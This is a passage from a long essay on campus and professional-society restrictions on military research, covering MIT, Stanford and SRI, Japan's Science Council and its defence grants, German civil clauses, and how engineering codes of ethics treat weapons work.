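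Lincoln's staff argued that belonging to MIT allowed them to give the Pentagon unwelcome advice. Chomsky did not question their honesty, but he pointed out that the Pentagon paid for the whole laboratory and that everyone in it needed security clearance, which narrowed the range of opinion. Paul Easton, a physicist who had left Lincoln in 1968, gave the panel some evidence for both views. He said his colleagues laughed at politicians who believed in missile defence but kept working on it, largely out of loyalty to their team. Their scepticism may still have improved the Pentagon's information.

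The panel had hoped that Lincoln would take on more civilian research, but after some projects on health and energy in the 1970s, the laboratory returned to military work. In the 1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative supplied about a quarter of its budget, even though MIT's president, Paul Gray, was publicly refusing to let the programme use the university's name. A second MIT review found in 1986 that Lincoln had not followed the panel's advice. The provost, John Deutch, said that the strategy "has just not worked out", but MIT kept the laboratory.

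### Stanford's sit-in and the sale of its institute

Most of Stanford's secret research took place on campus, in the Applied Electronics Laboratory. In 1967 a faculty committee examined the work, found that it did little harm to academic values, and defended students' right to take part.

Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) describes how quickly that position collapsed. Protesters occupied the laboratory on 9 April 1969, stayed for nine days, and used its print shop to publish exposés of its research. The dean of engineering, hoping to prevent stricter rules, then announced that his school would accept no more classified contracts. On 24 April the academic senate passed guidelines that in effect banned classified research from the campus.

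The guidelines affected about $2 million of classified contracts. One of the laboratories shut that autumn. Twenty-five of its staff moved to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a couple of miles away, with $800,000 in contracts, and six others went into business for themselves. At least 40% of the banned work, by value, therefore continued with the same people.

Stanford owned SRI, which it had founded in 1946 to do research for companies. The institute lost money until it turned to military contracts. By 1968 it had 1,500 professional staff and annual revenue of $64 million, and its projects included chemical weapons and methods of fighting guerrillas in Thailand. In 1969 SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts, while the university itself held $16.4 million.

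A committee of professors and students proposed selling the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) on condition that it gave up chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A minority wanted Stanford to take control and change the work, as many activists wanted at MIT. The trustees rejected both ideas and decided in May 1969 to separate from SRI without restrictions, because they thought limits would cripple it.

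SRI agreed to pay Stanford 1% of its revenue each year until the total reached $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would have been $580,000 a year for about 43 years. Stanford had less responsibility for the institute's military research after the sale, but still earned slightly more whenever SRI won another contract.

### Where the work went

Other universities were ready to take Pentagon money. Project THEMIS, which began in 1967, spread $88 million over universities in 42 states. It grew out of the 1965 policy of supporting research beyond the established centres and predated the protests of 1969, but it gave the Pentagon more universities to turn to when Stanford and MIT became reluctant. Northeastern University, across the river from MIT, courted defence firms. In the 1980s Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and Penn State grew into major centres of military research.

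Universities also learned to keep to their rules by dividing projects. In a 1988 issue on military research, Science for the People described new research centres that brought together universities, companies, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Some of these centres split their contracts so that the campus received only the unclassified part and a partner with cleared staff did the rest, so the sponsor still got the whole project.

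This was a more organised form of an old practice. In 1966 Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's electronics research, said that Harvard banned classified research but let its professors do such work as consultants or in joint programmes with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said.

### Protest, the Mansfield Amendment and falling budgets

Pentagon funding for universities fell sharply after the protests. Robert Krinsky, writing in Science for the People, calculated that it dropped by 22% between 1969 and 1970, after adjusting for inflation, and by 1975 was 48% below the 1969 level. He attributed the decline to opposition on campus, but Congress was also changing the rules and the budget at the time.

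In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. It barred the Pentagon from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The amendment restricted the purpose of research and did not mention secrecy or universities, so its effect was almost the opposite of a campus ban on classified work. A physicist might lose a loosely justified grant to study crystals, while an engineer's secret missile contract would easily pass the test. Professors who kept their Pentagon grants also found it harder to claim that the work had no military use.

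Congress soon weakened the amendment's wording, so that the secretary of defense needed only to see "a potential relationship" to a military function. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981) quotes a Pentagon research director who was often asked whether the amendment had stopped his department from supporting basic research, and who answered, "No, absolutely not." The strict version applied for only about a year, so it can't explain most of a decline that continued until 1975, although it may have made officials more cautious.

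The wider budget matters more. According to the same article, Pentagon spending on basic research peaked in 1965 and 1966, before most of the campus protests. The war was expensive, and the post-Sputnik growth in science funding was ending.

The contracts that Stanford's ban ruled out made up about an eighth of the university's military funding. If every university had lost the same share and nobody had replaced the money, campus bans would explain about a quarter of the 48% decline. The bans' real contribution must be much smaller, because many universities had little classified research or did not ban it.

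Pentagon funding for universities later recovered, even though Stanford and MIT still had their rules against classified research on campus. According to Krinsky, it more than doubled between 1977 and 1986, after inflation, and reached its highest level since at least 1960. Protest most clearly affected where the secret work took place, but it probably also had some indirect effect on funding, because it made the Mansfield Amendment easier to pass and the Pentagon more willing to look beyond the leading universities.

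### How a classified-research policy works now

Most leading American universities now keep secret research off their main campuses. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014), for example, bars classified research and contracts that let a sponsor decide whether researchers may publish.

MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* bars contract terms that would endanger the university's research environment, except in rare cases allowed under a separate section on open research. Under that section, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, the provost must approve a project in advance if the sponsor wants to classify the research process, the results or the source of the money, or to restrict publication or access in some other way. No provost approved such a project between 1975 and 2002.

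The section does not apply to Lincoln Laboratory, so a professor who wants to do secret work can go there. The 2002 committee recommended that MIT hold security clearances for professors who needed them, and it named Draper Laboratory as a place where they could read secret documents. It wanted firmer protection for students and advised that none should need a clearance to write a thesis.

Suppose a professor has an idea for a radar that can pick out small drones. Under these rules, the work could proceed as follows:

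1. On campus, the professor and her students develop the method with public data and publish it.
2. At Lincoln, she and the laboratory's staff test it on secret recordings of foreign drones.
3. A company builds the radar for the army.

The university does classified research only in the second step, which takes place where the rule does not apply. A university without its own laboratory can do much the same through a partner. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* places no limits on joint research that uses classified information if the information stays off campus. Researchers obtain their own clearances, and any related work on campus must remain open.

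Some universities leave more to administrators. Under the University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research*, a dean and the executive vice-president for research consider restricted projects, and if they disagree, the provost decides. Sponsors may review a paper and delay it briefly, typically for up to 90 days, and the policy does not count this as a power to approve publication. If a sponsor later makes a sensitive project classified, the university may end the contract.

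Universities have successfully defended openness when the Pentagon threatened it directly. In 1984 it proposed letting its reviewers restrict papers from some unclassified research. The presidents of MIT, Stanford and the California Institute of Technology told the White House that their universities would refuse such work, and the Pentagon's own head of research sided with them. In 1985 President Reagan directed the government to leave basic and applied university research normally unrestricted, and to classify it when national security required control. The Pentagon could not easily replace three such strong universities at once, and their demand also suited many of its own scientists.

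Universities also have a legal reason to keep their rules. American export law can treat explaining a technology to a foreign student as an export that needs a licence. Openly published research is generally exempt, but a project can lose that exemption if the university accepts limits on publication. The professor running it might then have to keep some of her foreign students out of the laboratory.

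### Why open research can still serve a weapon

Under these policies, universities judge a project by whether researchers can publish the results, which has little to do with whether the results will help someone build a weapon. A university could accept an open project on heat-resistant materials for missile nose cones and refuse a secret one on detecting banned nuclear tests. Under a civil clause like those some German universities have adopted, it would judge the research by its purpose instead.

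The purpose of research is also difficult to judge. In the autumn of 1969, Stanford students set up a course in which they examined about 100 of the university's Pentagon contracts. They compared what professors told them about the research with what military officials had written about it. The professors emphasised fundamental questions, while the officials emphasised military uses. The army's chief scientist told the students, "Basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." Leslie does not suggest that either side was lying. A study of how radio waves scatter can answer a question in physics and also improve a radar.

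Pentagon money remains important to American universities, which spent more than $8 billion of it on research in fiscal year 2023, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey. That total includes the Applied Physics Laboratory, a division of Johns Hopkins University that does a great deal of classified work, but not Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT still runs for the Pentagon. Lincoln now spends more than $1 billion a year and employs about 4,000 people.

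## Bans on military research at Japanese and German universities

Some universities in Japan and Germany restrict military research even when the results are open. In Japan, a statement by the national academy helped discourage most universities from applying to a defence ministry grant scheme for about six years, after which many began to apply. About 70 German institutions restrict military research through civil clauses, but there are few records of a clause stopping a project.

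### The Science Council's three statements

In 1950, members of the Science Council of Japan, which has represented the country's scientists since 1949, declared that they would never take part in research for war purposes. Tadaaki Kimoto, a historian of science, connects the promise with wartime work on poison gas, biological weapons and atomic bombs, and with experiments on people. Members said they also wanted to protect their integrity as scientists (original statement reprinted in Science Council of Japan, 2018). They repeated the promise in 1967, after news broke that the US Army had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan.

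Neither statement explained how to recognise research for war. Since 1954, Japan has had armed forces, which it calls self-defence forces, and some scientists thought helping them protect the country didn't count.

Military research became a practical question for Japanese universities in 2015, when the defence ministry began offering research grants to universities, public institutes and companies. Asonuma (2015) explained in *The Creation of the National Security Technology Research Promotion Scheme* that the ministry saw the boundary between civilian and military technology as blurred and wanted an efficient way to bring in good dual-use research.

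Takashi Onishi, the Science Council's president, believed that universities could do research for self-defence. He also headed Toyohashi University of Technology, which had won one of the first grants, for a material that filters out poison gas. In 2016 the Council set up a committee to reconsider its old statements, with Onishi as a member.

The committee did not adopt his view. In its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), the Science Council affirmed both earlier promises. It objected that the ministry wanted results that would help it develop defence equipment, and that ministry officials supervised the projects. It asked each university to set up a system to judge whether a proposal was appropriate, "both technologically and ethically", but did not tell universities to refuse the money.

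The Council's board adopted the statement on 24 March 2017 without holding the vote of all members that the committee had first proposed. A news report reprinted in Pacific Sentinel's *Science Council of Japan passes draft statement rejecting military research* (2017) said some board members wanted a quick decision and feared chaos in the general assembly. The Council had 210 members and represented about 840,000 scientists, according to France Diplomatie's *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, but without a vote, it is unknown how many of them agreed with the statement.

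### How universities enforced a statement without legal force

No law required universities to follow the Council, but the grant scheme's rules made it easy for them to do so, because researchers needed their employer's consent to apply. Administrators could therefore block an application from a professor who disagreed with the Council, and cite the country's main scientific body in doing so.

Shinshu University, in central Japan, would not let its researchers apply because the military might use their results. At Hokkaido University, an engineer won a grant in 2016 to study how air bubbles reduce the drag on a ship's hull, which could save fuel on a tanker or a warship. In 2018 the university gave up the grant and ended the project a year early, citing the Council's statement. Other universities preferred to check each case. Nagoya University now asks anyone interested in a grant to contact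 its research safety office, ideally three weeks before applying.

American rules against secrecy would have allowed all of this research. The ministry promises not to restrict publication, classify results or give researchers secret information, and the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency's *Briefing on the 2026 Call for Proposals* (2026) repeats those promises. The scheme, which the agency runs for the ministry, funds only basic research. Outside academics choose the winning proposals and do not score proposals on whether they could lead to military equipment.

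The Council and the agency disagreed mainly about how to interpret these facts. The agency chooses themes it hopes will be useful for defence. Its 23 themes for 2026 included hypersonic flight, explosions, high-power lasers and the control of several drones at once. Its staff advise on each project, but the rules bar them from changing a plan against the researcher's wishes. The ministry's influence therefore comes mainly from deciding which questions to fund, and a guarantee of free publication does not reduce that influence.

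### Applications before and after the 2017 statement

The grant scheme is an unusually good test of self-governance because companies and public institutes could also apply, and the Council's statement had much less influence over companies. The figures up to 2025 come from the agency. Those for 2026 come from J-CAST News' *Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi Welcomes Surge in University Applications* (2026) and *Applications for Japan's 'Military Research' Funding Surge* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik of a report by Japan's Kyodo News. Japan's fiscal year begins in April.

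| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | University applications | University awards | Other applications | Other awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 4 | 51 | 5 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 0 | 82 | 14 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 3 | 61 | 17 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 3 | 92 | 18 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 2 | 111 | 19 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 5 | 79 | 18 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 1 | 91 | 23 |
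| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 5 | 96 | 18 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 8 | 159 | 17 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 20 | 217 | 29 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 30 | 269 | 17 |

University applications fell by 60% in 2016, the year before the statement. But applications from companies and institutes fell by 59%, so ethical objections at universities probably contributed little to the decline. The first round had accepted only nine of 109 proposals, and many applicants may have decided that applying again was not worth the effort.

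In 2017 the government raised the budget eighteenfold, which The Japan Times (2017) reported while the Council was still debating its statement. Companies and institutes submitted almost four times as many proposals as the year before, while universities submitted 22, one fewer than the year before. If university proposals had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 90. By 2019 the number had fallen to nine.

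Something specific to universities was holding them back, most likely the Council's year of debate and its statement. The gap of 68 applications probably overstates their effect, because the large grants introduced that year may have suited companies better. The table also counts only the lead researcher's institution, so it would miss a professor who joined a company's project, and the agency lets partner institutions keep their names out of its announcements.

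### Why universities came back

The scheme's budget cannot explain the later rise. It grew by 28% between 2022 and 2026, while university applications grew 26-fold.

The security climate explains part of the rise in university applications. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that December the Japanese government decided to roughly double defence spending. But applications from companies and institutes, which faced the same climate, only tripled. If university applications had also tripled, there would have been about 33 in 2026, not 291.

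In a July 2022 letter, the Council told the government that dual-use research could no longer be neatly separated from other research. Asia Education Review calls this a reversal and connects it with the rise in applications. The Council did not withdraw its 2017 statement, but administrators who wanted to approve applications could now cite the letter. Because the letter came five months after the invasion, it is impossible to tell from the figures which of the two mattered more.

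A shortage of money made the grants more attractive. The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun's editorial *Universities and Military Research* (2026) blames cuts in state funding since 2004, which it compares to starving the universities into surrender. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) also points to financial pressure, along with geopolitical instability. But universities were also short of money between 2018 and 2022, when they submitted about ten proposals a year. They applied in greater numbers only when the objections weakened.

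The ministry also changed what it funds. In 2025 it introduced subsidies, closed to companies, for researchers' own projects, and in 2026 it added medicine to its themes, including the treatment of wounds and post-traumatic stress. Of the 47 awards in 2026, 14 were subsidies and 11 were for medical research. A university committee can approve a new treatment for injuries more easily than a study of hypersonic flight. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defence minister, said the applications showed that academics' attitude to defence had "clearly changed", but some academics may have changed their minds only about particular kinds of research.

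The 30 university awards went to 19 universities, 11 of them first-time winners, according to *Dual-Use Research* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata. Shinshu, one of the first-time winners, had lifted its ban in November 2025 and won three awards, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The university said it had reviewed its proposals strictly, but the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun complained that it had not explained how. Shinshu could still claim to be following the 2017 statement, because the Council had asked universities only to review proposals.

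Nagoya University, whose 1987 Peace Charter rejects military research, also won an award, for communications research. At a protest meeting that October, emeritus professor Junosuke Yasukawa argued that the charter had been too weak from the start because it did not mention the university's own part in the war. China National Radio, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported his remarks in *Japanese Groups Rally Against Military Use of University Research* (2026).

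### The law that reorganised the Council

The Council suffered politically for its position. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 new members it had nominated, without fully explaining why. The governing party then pressed to reorganise the Council, and parliament passed a law to do so in June 2025.

On 1 October 2026 the Council stopped being an organ of the state and became a special public corporation. It elected Kazuto Kato, an emeritus professor at Osaka University, as its first president under the new law, and he promised to protect its independence (Akahata, *Science Council Becomes a Corporation*, 2026). The Council now chooses its own members, so a prime minister can no longer block them as Suga did. But the prime minister appoints the auditors who inspect its business, and a committee in the Cabinet Office evaluates its work. Supporters of the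 change said an academy that wanted independence should not be part of the government. Opponents feared that officials would use the audits and evaluations to discourage criticism.

The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun suggests that the reorganisation weakened universities' resistance to military research. The dates support this only weakly. Applications for the 2025 grants closed in May 2025, before parliament passed the law, and applications for 2026 closed more than four months before it took effect. The law may have influenced the 2026 applicants, who knew it was coming, but applications were already surging.

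Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the government adopted a strategy to set up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, where researchers from different institutions would work together. The strategy is part of a policy to build foundations for defence-related research. In November, Akahata's *Weapons Research Commissioned from Universities* (2026) reported that the ministry wanted to start commissioning weapons research from universities in fiscal 2027. Akahata opposes such research, and the plan still needed money in the next budget. If the ministry goes ahead, universities will find it harder to defend their work as basic science with some possible military use.

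### What a German civil clause does

The University of Bremen adopted Germany's first university civil clause in 1986. Its academic senate rejected any part in research with a military use or purpose, and asked members to turn down research topics and funding that could serve armament. Many later clauses are softer. The University of Tübingen's constitution, for example, has said since 2010 that teaching, research and study should serve peaceful purposes. The Technical University of Darmstadt adopted a stricter clause in 2012, which commits research to peaceful goals and directs it towards civilian use.

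A rule that allows only "civilian" research is stricter than one that allows only "peaceful" research. A professor who believes that a well-armed democracy prevents war can say that a better radar for the German army serves peace, but would find it much harder to call the radar civilian.

Campaigners for civil clauses count about 70 German universities and colleges that have one, or roughly one in six. Some adopted their clauses voluntarily, and others did so because their state required it. North Rhine-Westphalia wrote a commitment to peace into its higher education law in 2014, and a new government removed it in 2019. Bremen has required its universities to have civil clauses since 2015. Clauses required by a state are regulation rather than self-governance, and they can disappear when voters choose a different government.

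Enforcement is weak. At Darmstadt, researchers first examine their own projects, and an ethics committee considers doubtful cases. Many other universities have no regular procedure. German law also gives professors a strong right to accept outside money for research, which a university may restrict only on narrow grounds, so a university that tried to stop a professor might have to defend itself in court. A Japanese university, by contrast, could block a defence grant by withholding its consent.

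Karlsruhe's nuclear research centre had been limited to peaceful purposes since 1956. In 2009 it merged with the University of Karlsruhe, which had done radio research for the German military, to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Students voted by 63% to 37% to extend the peaceful-purposes rule to the whole institute, but the state kept it only for the former research centre.

Research with military funding has also gone ahead at universities whose clauses covered everyone. In 2013 German journalists found that the Pentagon had paid for research at more than 20 German universities and institutes since 2000, including the University of Bremen. In 2011 the head of OHB, a Bremen space company that had built spy satellites for the German military, had urged the university to drop its clause. OHB was then paying for a professorship there. The academic senate reaffirmed the clause in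 2012, which showed some independence from a donor, although the clause had not kept out all military money.

Examples of a German university publicly refusing a project under its civil clause are hard to find. The clauses may still have an effect, because a professor who expects a dispute can drop an idea before writing a proposal, and a company can take a project to another university. But without records of such cases, supporters cannot show how much research the clauses have prevented.

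### Bavaria's ban on civil clauses

A Bavarian law to support the armed forces made civil clauses illegal from 1 August 2024. It lets Germany and its NATO allies use university research for military purposes. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and must do so if the state's science ministry decides that national security requires it.

No Bavarian university had a civil clause when the law passed, so the ban on clauses did not remove any. The duty to cooperate could matter more. A university without a clause can still decline a project because it has other priorities, but the law lets the ministry overrule it in some cases.

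In early 2025 a teachers' union, peace groups and about 200 individuals challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court, using a procedure that lets anyone contest a Bavarian law without showing personal harm. They argued that the state was violating universities' freedom to decide what they research. A victory would restore universities' right to adopt a clause but would not require any to adopt one.

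Pressure on civil clauses grew elsewhere as Germany rearmed. In March 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending from the constitutional limit on government debt, and the 2026 budget provided about €108 billion for defence. The new governing parties promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and cooperation between civilian and military researchers. The Technical University of Munich, which had no civil clause, set up an alliance for security and defence research in 2025. The federal government cannot simply copy Bavaria's ban on civil clauses, because the states make most of the law on universities. Bremen still required civil clauses in 2025.

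### Whose academic freedom?

Both sides in Germany cite the same sentence of the constitution, which says that research and teaching are free. Klaus Ferdinand Gärditz, a constitutional lawyer, argues that this freedom belongs to the individual researcher and that a majority of colleagues cannot vote to restrict it. Erhard Denninger, another constitutional lawyer, concluded in a 2009 opinion on the Karlsruhe merger that a civil clause was permissible, partly because the constitution also commits Germany to peace.

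Gärditz's argument is persuasive against an enforceable ban on a professor's own research. It is weaker against a university that declines to run a military laboratory or sign a partnership with an arms company, since no professor has a right to either. The argument also counts against Bavaria's law, which lets officials require a university to cooperate with the armed forces.

Supporters of military research say that a democracy needs good weapons to defend itself, and that scientists who live under its protection should not treat the work as shameful. The invasion of Ukraine made this argument much more convincing to Germans and Japanese, who had lived for decades under American protection. Even if the supporters are right, universities in particular must do the work only if they have skills the armed forces cannot find elsewhere.

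Supporters of the restrictions point to what happened when universities served the state without question. Engineers at Darmstadt worked on the V-2 rocket, which the Nazi government fired at London and Antwerp, and Japanese universities supplied doctors for biological weapons research. Today's researchers can publish their results and refuse a grant, which makes a repeat much less likely. But a university that depends on a defence ministry for much of its income may find it hard to refuse when the ministry asks for something worse. The Japanese Council worried about that kind of dependence.

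Dual-use research is difficult to regulate by either its funder or its possible uses. A committee that considers only who is paying can reach a clear decision, but it may reject military funding for a burn treatment and accept a civilian grant for a better drone battery. Judging research by its possible uses requires guesswork, because almost any advance in materials or computing could help an army. The best compromise is probably to consider the purpose written into the contract and any control the sponsor has over the work. That would exclude a project to improve a missile but allow most basic research, including much of what the Japanese ministry has funded.

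### Did the armed forces go without?

In Japan the grants went mostly to researchers outside universities. Companies and public institutes received 95 of the 109 awards the ministry made from 2018 to 2022, when universities were most reluctant. The ministry may have funded weaker proposals than it wanted, but it did not struggle to find applicants.

The scheme is also small, with ¥12.9 billion for 2026, or about 0.14% of the ¥9.04 trillion defence budget given in *Key Points of the Fiscal 2026 Defence Budget*. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and other companies develop most of Japan's missiles, ships and aircraft, and the ministry has its own research centres. In 2023 one of its teams test-fired a ship-mounted railgun, which uses electricity to launch projectiles.

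The defence ministry can also use civilian research it doesn't fund. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Efforts to Strengthen the Comprehensive Defence System* describes how officials match other ministries' projects to military needs, then watch the results for anything useful. A scientist who would never apply to the defence ministry may still be working on one of these projects. In energy, sensing and computing alone, officials matched 90 projects worth ¥129.8 billion for fiscal 2026, ten times the budget of the defence grants.

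Any harm to Japanese weapons development would take a long time to appear, because basic research from 2018 might not reach the armed forces until the 2030s or later. The ministry may have missed some original ideas without the universities, but no Japanese weapon is known to have been delayed or cancelled as a result.

The German armed forces had even more alternatives. They run two universities of their own, and several institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, a large public research organisation, work on radar, explosives and sensors with defence ministry money. Fraunhofer directors often hold professorships at nearby universities, so a professor can do military research at the institute and civilian research on campus. Companies such as Rheinmetall and Hensoldt design the equipment. Germany ran short of ammunition after 2022 mainly because of years of small orders and too few production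 lines, which university researchers could have done little to change.

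## Engineering and computing codes of ethics

Professional societies' codes of ethics apply to members wherever they work, including at the companies and government laboratories that employ most weapons engineers, where university rules don't apply. The codes for biologists and chemists are mainly about weapons banned by treaty. Under the engineering and computing codes, members should protect the public but may build any lawful weapon.

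### What four codes require

IEEE, the engineers' institute that Joseph Meyer of the NSA warned in 1977, adopted its current code in June 2020, according to Idaho State University. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, last revised its code in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, published a new code in 2018 (ACM 2018). The VDI, Germany's largest engineering association, adopted principles in 2002 and has since updated them.

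| Code | On harm and public safety | On raising the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public |
| NSPE | The same words | If overruled when lives are at risk, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
| ACM | Intentional harm must be "ethically justified", and members must minimise all harm | Report risks, and consider whistle-blowing if leaders do nothing |
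| VDI (2002) | Human rights come before usefulness | As a last resort, alert the public or refuse to continue |

The IEEE code also has a clause on injuring others, but it appears among the rules on treating people fairly and covers "false or malicious actions, rumors or any other verbal or physical abuses". It addresses bullying and slander, so building a missile that works as designed does not violate it.

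Much depends on who counts as the public, which neither IEEE nor the NSPE defines. An engineer who thinks of her fellow citizens can argue that a better missile protects them, but if she includes everyone the missile might hit, she will find it much harder to say that she holds the public's safety paramount. In practice engineers have taken the first view. NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies’ Codes of Ethics* (2019) lists the duty to hold public safety paramount in the code of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, many of whose members design missiles and military aircraft.

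The ACM dealt with weapons more directly. Its 1992 code told members to avoid harming others. In a letter to Communications of the ACM replying to a December 2015 editorial, a reader argued that the code already settled the debate about autonomous weapons. The team that rewrote the code ruled out that reading by adding a sentence about harm that is "an intentional part of the system". According to a footnote in the annotated draft (ACM 2017), the sentence shows that the code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

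Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, objected to the change. The draft told members to minimise unintended harm but not intended harm. Under that principle, a team choosing between a bomb that disabled electronics and a hydrogen bomb would have had no duty to pick the less deadly one. The final version covers all harm. Becker had publicly criticised the draft before that, but he does not know whether his criticism led to the revision.

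His other main objection still applies. The people who build a harmful system decide for themselves whether the harm is justified, whereas a university researcher who wants to experiment on people needs approval from an ethics board. Many governments have lawyers review new weapons, but those lawyers check whether a weapon is legal, which is a narrower question than the one the ACM asks its members.

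The German principles are advice on how to make a decision. In his foreword to VDI's *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (2002), the association's president wrote that they should guide engineers when their responsibilities conflict. An earlier statement, from 1950, was more forceful. It urged engineers not to bow to people who despised human rights and misused technology, which German engineers would have understood, five years after the Nazi defeat, as a reference to the Nazis. Neither text rules out weapons for a lawful army.

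### Applying the codes to an armed drone

Suppose a defence company asks an engineer to improve the software that picks out military trucks in video from an armed drone. A human operator still approves each strike. The existing software wrongly flags 10% of the civilian trucks it checks, and the new version would flag only 4%. But the new version is also faster, so it could check 3,000 civilian trucks a month instead of 1,000. It would then wrongly flag 120 a month, up from 100.

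The IEEE code requires a researcher to be "honest and realistic in stating claims", so she should report both error rates, not just the better one. She should also disclose the danger to civilians if she counts them as part of the public. The code allows her to finish the work after making these disclosures.

If the drone engineer's manager ignores her warning, the NSPE code requires her to notify her employer or the client, here the army, and any other appropriate authority. In *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, an opinion on a driverless vehicle, NSPE's ethics board advised an engineer to state his safety concerns clearly and, if necessary, propose more study before anyone used the system. The drone engineer could do the same. But she must also act as a faithful agent of her employer and keep its information confidential unless the law or the code allows otherwise, so she would have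 trouble justifying a leak to a newspaper.

Under the ACM code, she must first decide whether the killing is ethically justified. If she thinks it is, she must minimise the harm, but the code does not specify whether that means fewer mistakes per truck or fewer in total. She could propose a limit on how many trucks the drones examine, or a second check by the operator. If she thinks the killing is wrong, she can turn the job down, because under the code her "ethical judgment should be the final guide" in deciding whether to accept it.

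The ACM's *Case Study* describes a similar but fictional contractor, Q Industries, which makes robotic vehicles that police and armies use in war zones and at peaceful protests. After crowds damage some of the vehicles, Q adds facial recognition, then tear gas, and finally agrees to governments' secret requests for lethal weapons. Several engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaching their confidentiality agreements. The ACM concludes that the harm is not justified and that the engineers are right to speak out, but it also considers the lawsuit justified and expects the engineers to accept the consequences.

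The ACM objected to the risk that Q's machines would suppress free speech and hurt or kill innocent people without due process. A drone that attacks an enemy army's trucks might not raise those objections. In another imaginary case, from the ACM's booklet for teachers, a programmer is writing guidance code for a bomb meant to destroy missile sites. He writes it carelessly because he thinks the explosion is too large for accuracy to matter much. Students must identify the parts of the code of ethics that he overlooked. They can criticise his targeting without deciding whether he should be working on a bomb.

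A German engineer would have to weigh the drone's military value against the rights of the people it might kill. The preamble to the current edition of VDI's *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* mentions the growing autonomy of technical systems as a new challenge for engineers' responsibility. That applies well to her software, but she would still have to make the decision herself.

She could therefore accept or refuse the work under any of the four codes, and none would guarantee her job if she refused. German courts have offered more protection. In the late 1980s, doctors at a drug company refused to help develop an anti-nausea medicine after learning that soldiers might take it in a nuclear war, and the company dismissed them. In 1989 Germany's highest labour court ruled that an employer must take a serious objection of conscience into account when assigning work, but may dismiss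 the employee if it has no other work for them.

### Who can complain and what a member can lose

Anyone can file a complaint against an IEEE member, generally within five years. Under the bylaws in IEEE (2022), a hearing board needs a two-thirds vote to find misconduct, and two-thirds of the directors present must then agree. The directors can reprimand, suspend or expel the member, or take away a senior grade. Much of the conduct committee's work is educational, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*.

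An engineer is more likely to need help against an employer than against a colleague. IEEE's bylaws allow it to support people who risk their livelihoods by following its code, including in court. It did this in 1975 for three engineers who had lost their jobs after warning about the automatic train controls on San Francisco's new commuter railway. But IEEE does not accept complaints about members' employers through its present reporting line, and it advises members with such problems to find their own lawyer or talk to the employer.

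ACM members normally have 180 days to report a colleague. The listed penalties range from a letter of admonishment, through a ban from conferences or publications, to expulsion. The ACM can decline any case, including one in which another organisation has a greater interest. A complaint about a secret weapons contract would probably fit that description, since the defence ministry would have more at stake than the ACM and would control most of the evidence.

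Few people use the procedure. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that the society received five to ten complaints a year under its ethics code, and that only two to five were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. It received roughly 100 a year about plagiarism and other publishing offences. The outcomes are mostly confidential, though IEEE occasionally announces a penalty. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) reported a five-year suspension under the clause on harassment.

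No member of IEEE, the ACM, the NSPE or the VDI is publicly known to have been disciplined for weapons work. A case could have been kept confidential, but there is little reason to expect one, because helping to build a lawful weapon does not violate these organizations' codes.

Expulsion from a professional society would seldom end an engineer's career. Neither IEEE nor the ACM issues licences, and people can work as programmers or electrical engineers without joining. The NSPE's members do hold licences, but state boards grant and can revoke them under their own rules, while the society's ethics board only gives opinions. Most American states do not require engineers employed by manufacturers to have a licence, so many of the people who design missiles do not have one.

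Competition law might prevent an American society from adopting a stricter code. The NSPE once barred members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, and the NSPE code still carries a notice that a court ordered the rule's removal. A ban on weapons contracts would have a different motive and might survive a legal challenge, but a society's lawyers would certainly warn of the risk. According to the notice in the NSPE code, individual engineers and firms may still refuse to bid for work.

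### Do codes change decisions?

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 written scenarios, on subjects such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. They told some participants to consider the code, and found no effect when they compared those participants' answers with a control group's.

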